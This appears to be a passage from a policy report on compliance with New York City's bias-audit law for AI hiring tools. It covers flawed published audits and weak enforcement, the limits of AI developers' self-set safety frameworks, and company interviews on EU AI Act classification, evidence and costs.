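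Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

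With a pass mark, employers above it could publish with more confidence, but those below it would have even more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published one.

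In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all of the 386 ratios in their smaller sample were above that level. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The city's example contains 23 ratios. If each had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such audits would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.97^23 ≈ 0.50). Real ratios are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone, so an audit of the CV tool that looked only at sex could easily have missed the groups with the worst results.

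The figures are often unreliable because in 83% of the audits the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the CV tool selects 160 of 400 men and 140 of 400 women, and another 100 applicants have not stated their sex. The published ratio for women, which leaves out those 100, is 35/40, or 0.88. If all 100 were women, the ratio would be 0.70 if the tool had rejected them all (140/500 = 28%) and 1.20 if it had selected them all (240/500 = 48%).

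Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the published audits. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the deliberately extreme and unlikely case that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same make-up as the others.

Pooling data across jobs can also hide disparities within each job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and the tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women for the first, and 30% of men and 50% of women for the second. The ratio for the less selected sex is 0.6 in each job, but the pooled ratio is 1.00 because the tool has selected 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for overlooking this distinction, and notes that the official example seems to merge data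 from different jobs and employers.

Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data. About one in six reports used test data, and in some of them the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit reveals nothing about the tool, because random scores favour no group however the tool behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute part of the difficulty to the rules, which specify the calculation but largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

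Even the fixed formula caused confusion. Auditors divide by the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to consider when finding the highest rate.

Compliance with the duty to repeat the audit each year is harder to assess. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up reports from 2024 for 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have failed to repeat the audit, and some may have stopped using the tool. The law also requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it. This is a clearer breach, because an employer that publishes an audit almost certainly knows about the law.

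### One problem or seventeen

New York City relies mostly on complaints to find violations. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people, on its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, to report employers that have used a tool without the required audit. But applicants who received no notice may not know that a tool was used, so employers that skip both the audit and the notice are the least likely to attract a complaint.

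In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline and that 75% of them never reached the department.

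The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Some of those might not stand up in a hearing, but both teams had the same evidence and the same fixed rules, so the difference must come largely from how carefully they looked. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

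The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Interviews and demonstrations matter most because they can show whether a company without an audit needed one.

By late 2026 the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department asks. The Chief's newspaper report *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a commissioner who stressed enforcing the city's existing laws at a council hearing in October. The counts above are too old to show whether more employers publish audits as a result, and nobody appears to have repeated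 the 2023 count.

### When a developer sets its own trigger

Null compliance can arise under any rule whose scope depends on facts that only the regulated company knows. The safety frameworks of the largest AI developers are a likely case, because each developer sets its own capability thresholds and tests its own models. An outsider can check whether a developer has published a framework, just as Wright's students could look for an audit. But if the developer then releases a model without extra safeguards, the published documents may not show whether the model stayed below the threshold or the developer ignored its framework.

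This is an inference from how the frameworks work, not a count of breaches. But it suggests that counting published frameworks, or companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, would measure adoption and little else. Someone would have to see the test results to measure compliance.

The AI Act has a milder version of the problem. A system on its list of sensitive uses counts as high-risk only if it poses a significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, cite an assumption that 10% to 20% of the EU's AI companies make or distribute high-risk systems. Among 1,000 companies, that would be 100 to 200. If only 60 companies declared a high-risk system, an authority could estimate that another 40 to 140 should have done so, but it would not know which ones, and the estimate could be wrong.

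### What AI providers say about the EU's requirements

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and about 4,000 staff, including the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The OECD's website carries only a short post summarising their study, *Making digital regulation work*, which attributes the study to the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, although it is often linked with the OECD.

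All three authors have ties to the industry. Kilian sits on the association's board and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute. An industry association has reason to stress the burden of regulation, and a testing company gains from rules that require tests. The interviews are still useful for showing what confuses companies, but they are weaker evidence of how many are confused.

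Interviewees complained mainly that they did not know what evidence would be enough. A manufacturing firm could document how it had developed its system, but was unsure which methods of validating the system's performance an authority would accept. Others were similarly unsure about tests for bias and robustness. The maker of the CV tool would have the same problem when defending a 3-point or an 8-point gap.

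Kilian and colleagues contrast this with ISO/IEC 27001, which they describe as better established. Companies seem to find that standard clearer because auditors have had years to settle what counts as proof, rather than because its content is fixed, since its controls are also selectable. For some requirements, Kilian and colleagues favour standards that set a target and leave the method open over those that prescribe one.

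New York's fixed formula specifies which ratio employers must publish, but it still produced impossible values and audits of random numbers. Neither the New York studies nor the European interviews compare a fixed and an open version of the same duty, so they cannot show which version companies would carry out more fully. A regulator could test this by giving half of a group of similar employers a set audit procedure, letting the other half design their own, and having one outside team retest all the tools.

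Classification was the other common difficulty. A maker of engineering simulations did not know whether its product would become high-risk once customers used it to control operations as well as to design them. A health care company knew that medical device law covered its imaging software, but was less sure how adding a language model affected the classification. The CV tool is easier to classify because the Act names recruitment as a high-risk use, although its maker might have similar doubts about a feature that only schedules interviews.

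A second set of interviews produced similar findings. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants in autumn 2025. It reports broad support for the Act's aims but also concern about how to put them into practice, and human oversight was a recurring worry.

Some providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of managers' time. A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies expected costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year. The post on the OECD's website gives the costs for small and medium-sized firms as "starting at approximately €200k annually", which is higher than the lowest figure in the study unless managers' time adds a good deal to it. The companies made their forecasts before they had seen the finished standards.

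Even so, the cost falls more heavily on small firms. For a CV-tool company with eight employees, €200,000 a year is €25,000 per employee. A company with 800 employees could spend five times as much and pay only €1,250 per employee. Kilian and colleagues expect companies outside the high-risk category to follow the standards to reassure customers, so some firms may take on the cost voluntarily.

The interviewees also wanted more time. Those with experience of similar rules said they needed at least 12 months to put such rules into practice, but under the early 2025 timetable they would have had about six. Lawmakers have since postponed the rules, so the CV tool's maker has more than 13 months between the citation of the quality management standard and the compliance deadline. The maker will have less than 12 months to apply any standard that the Commission cites after 2 December 2026, and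 the standards on bias, accuracy and human oversight were still unfinished that autumn.
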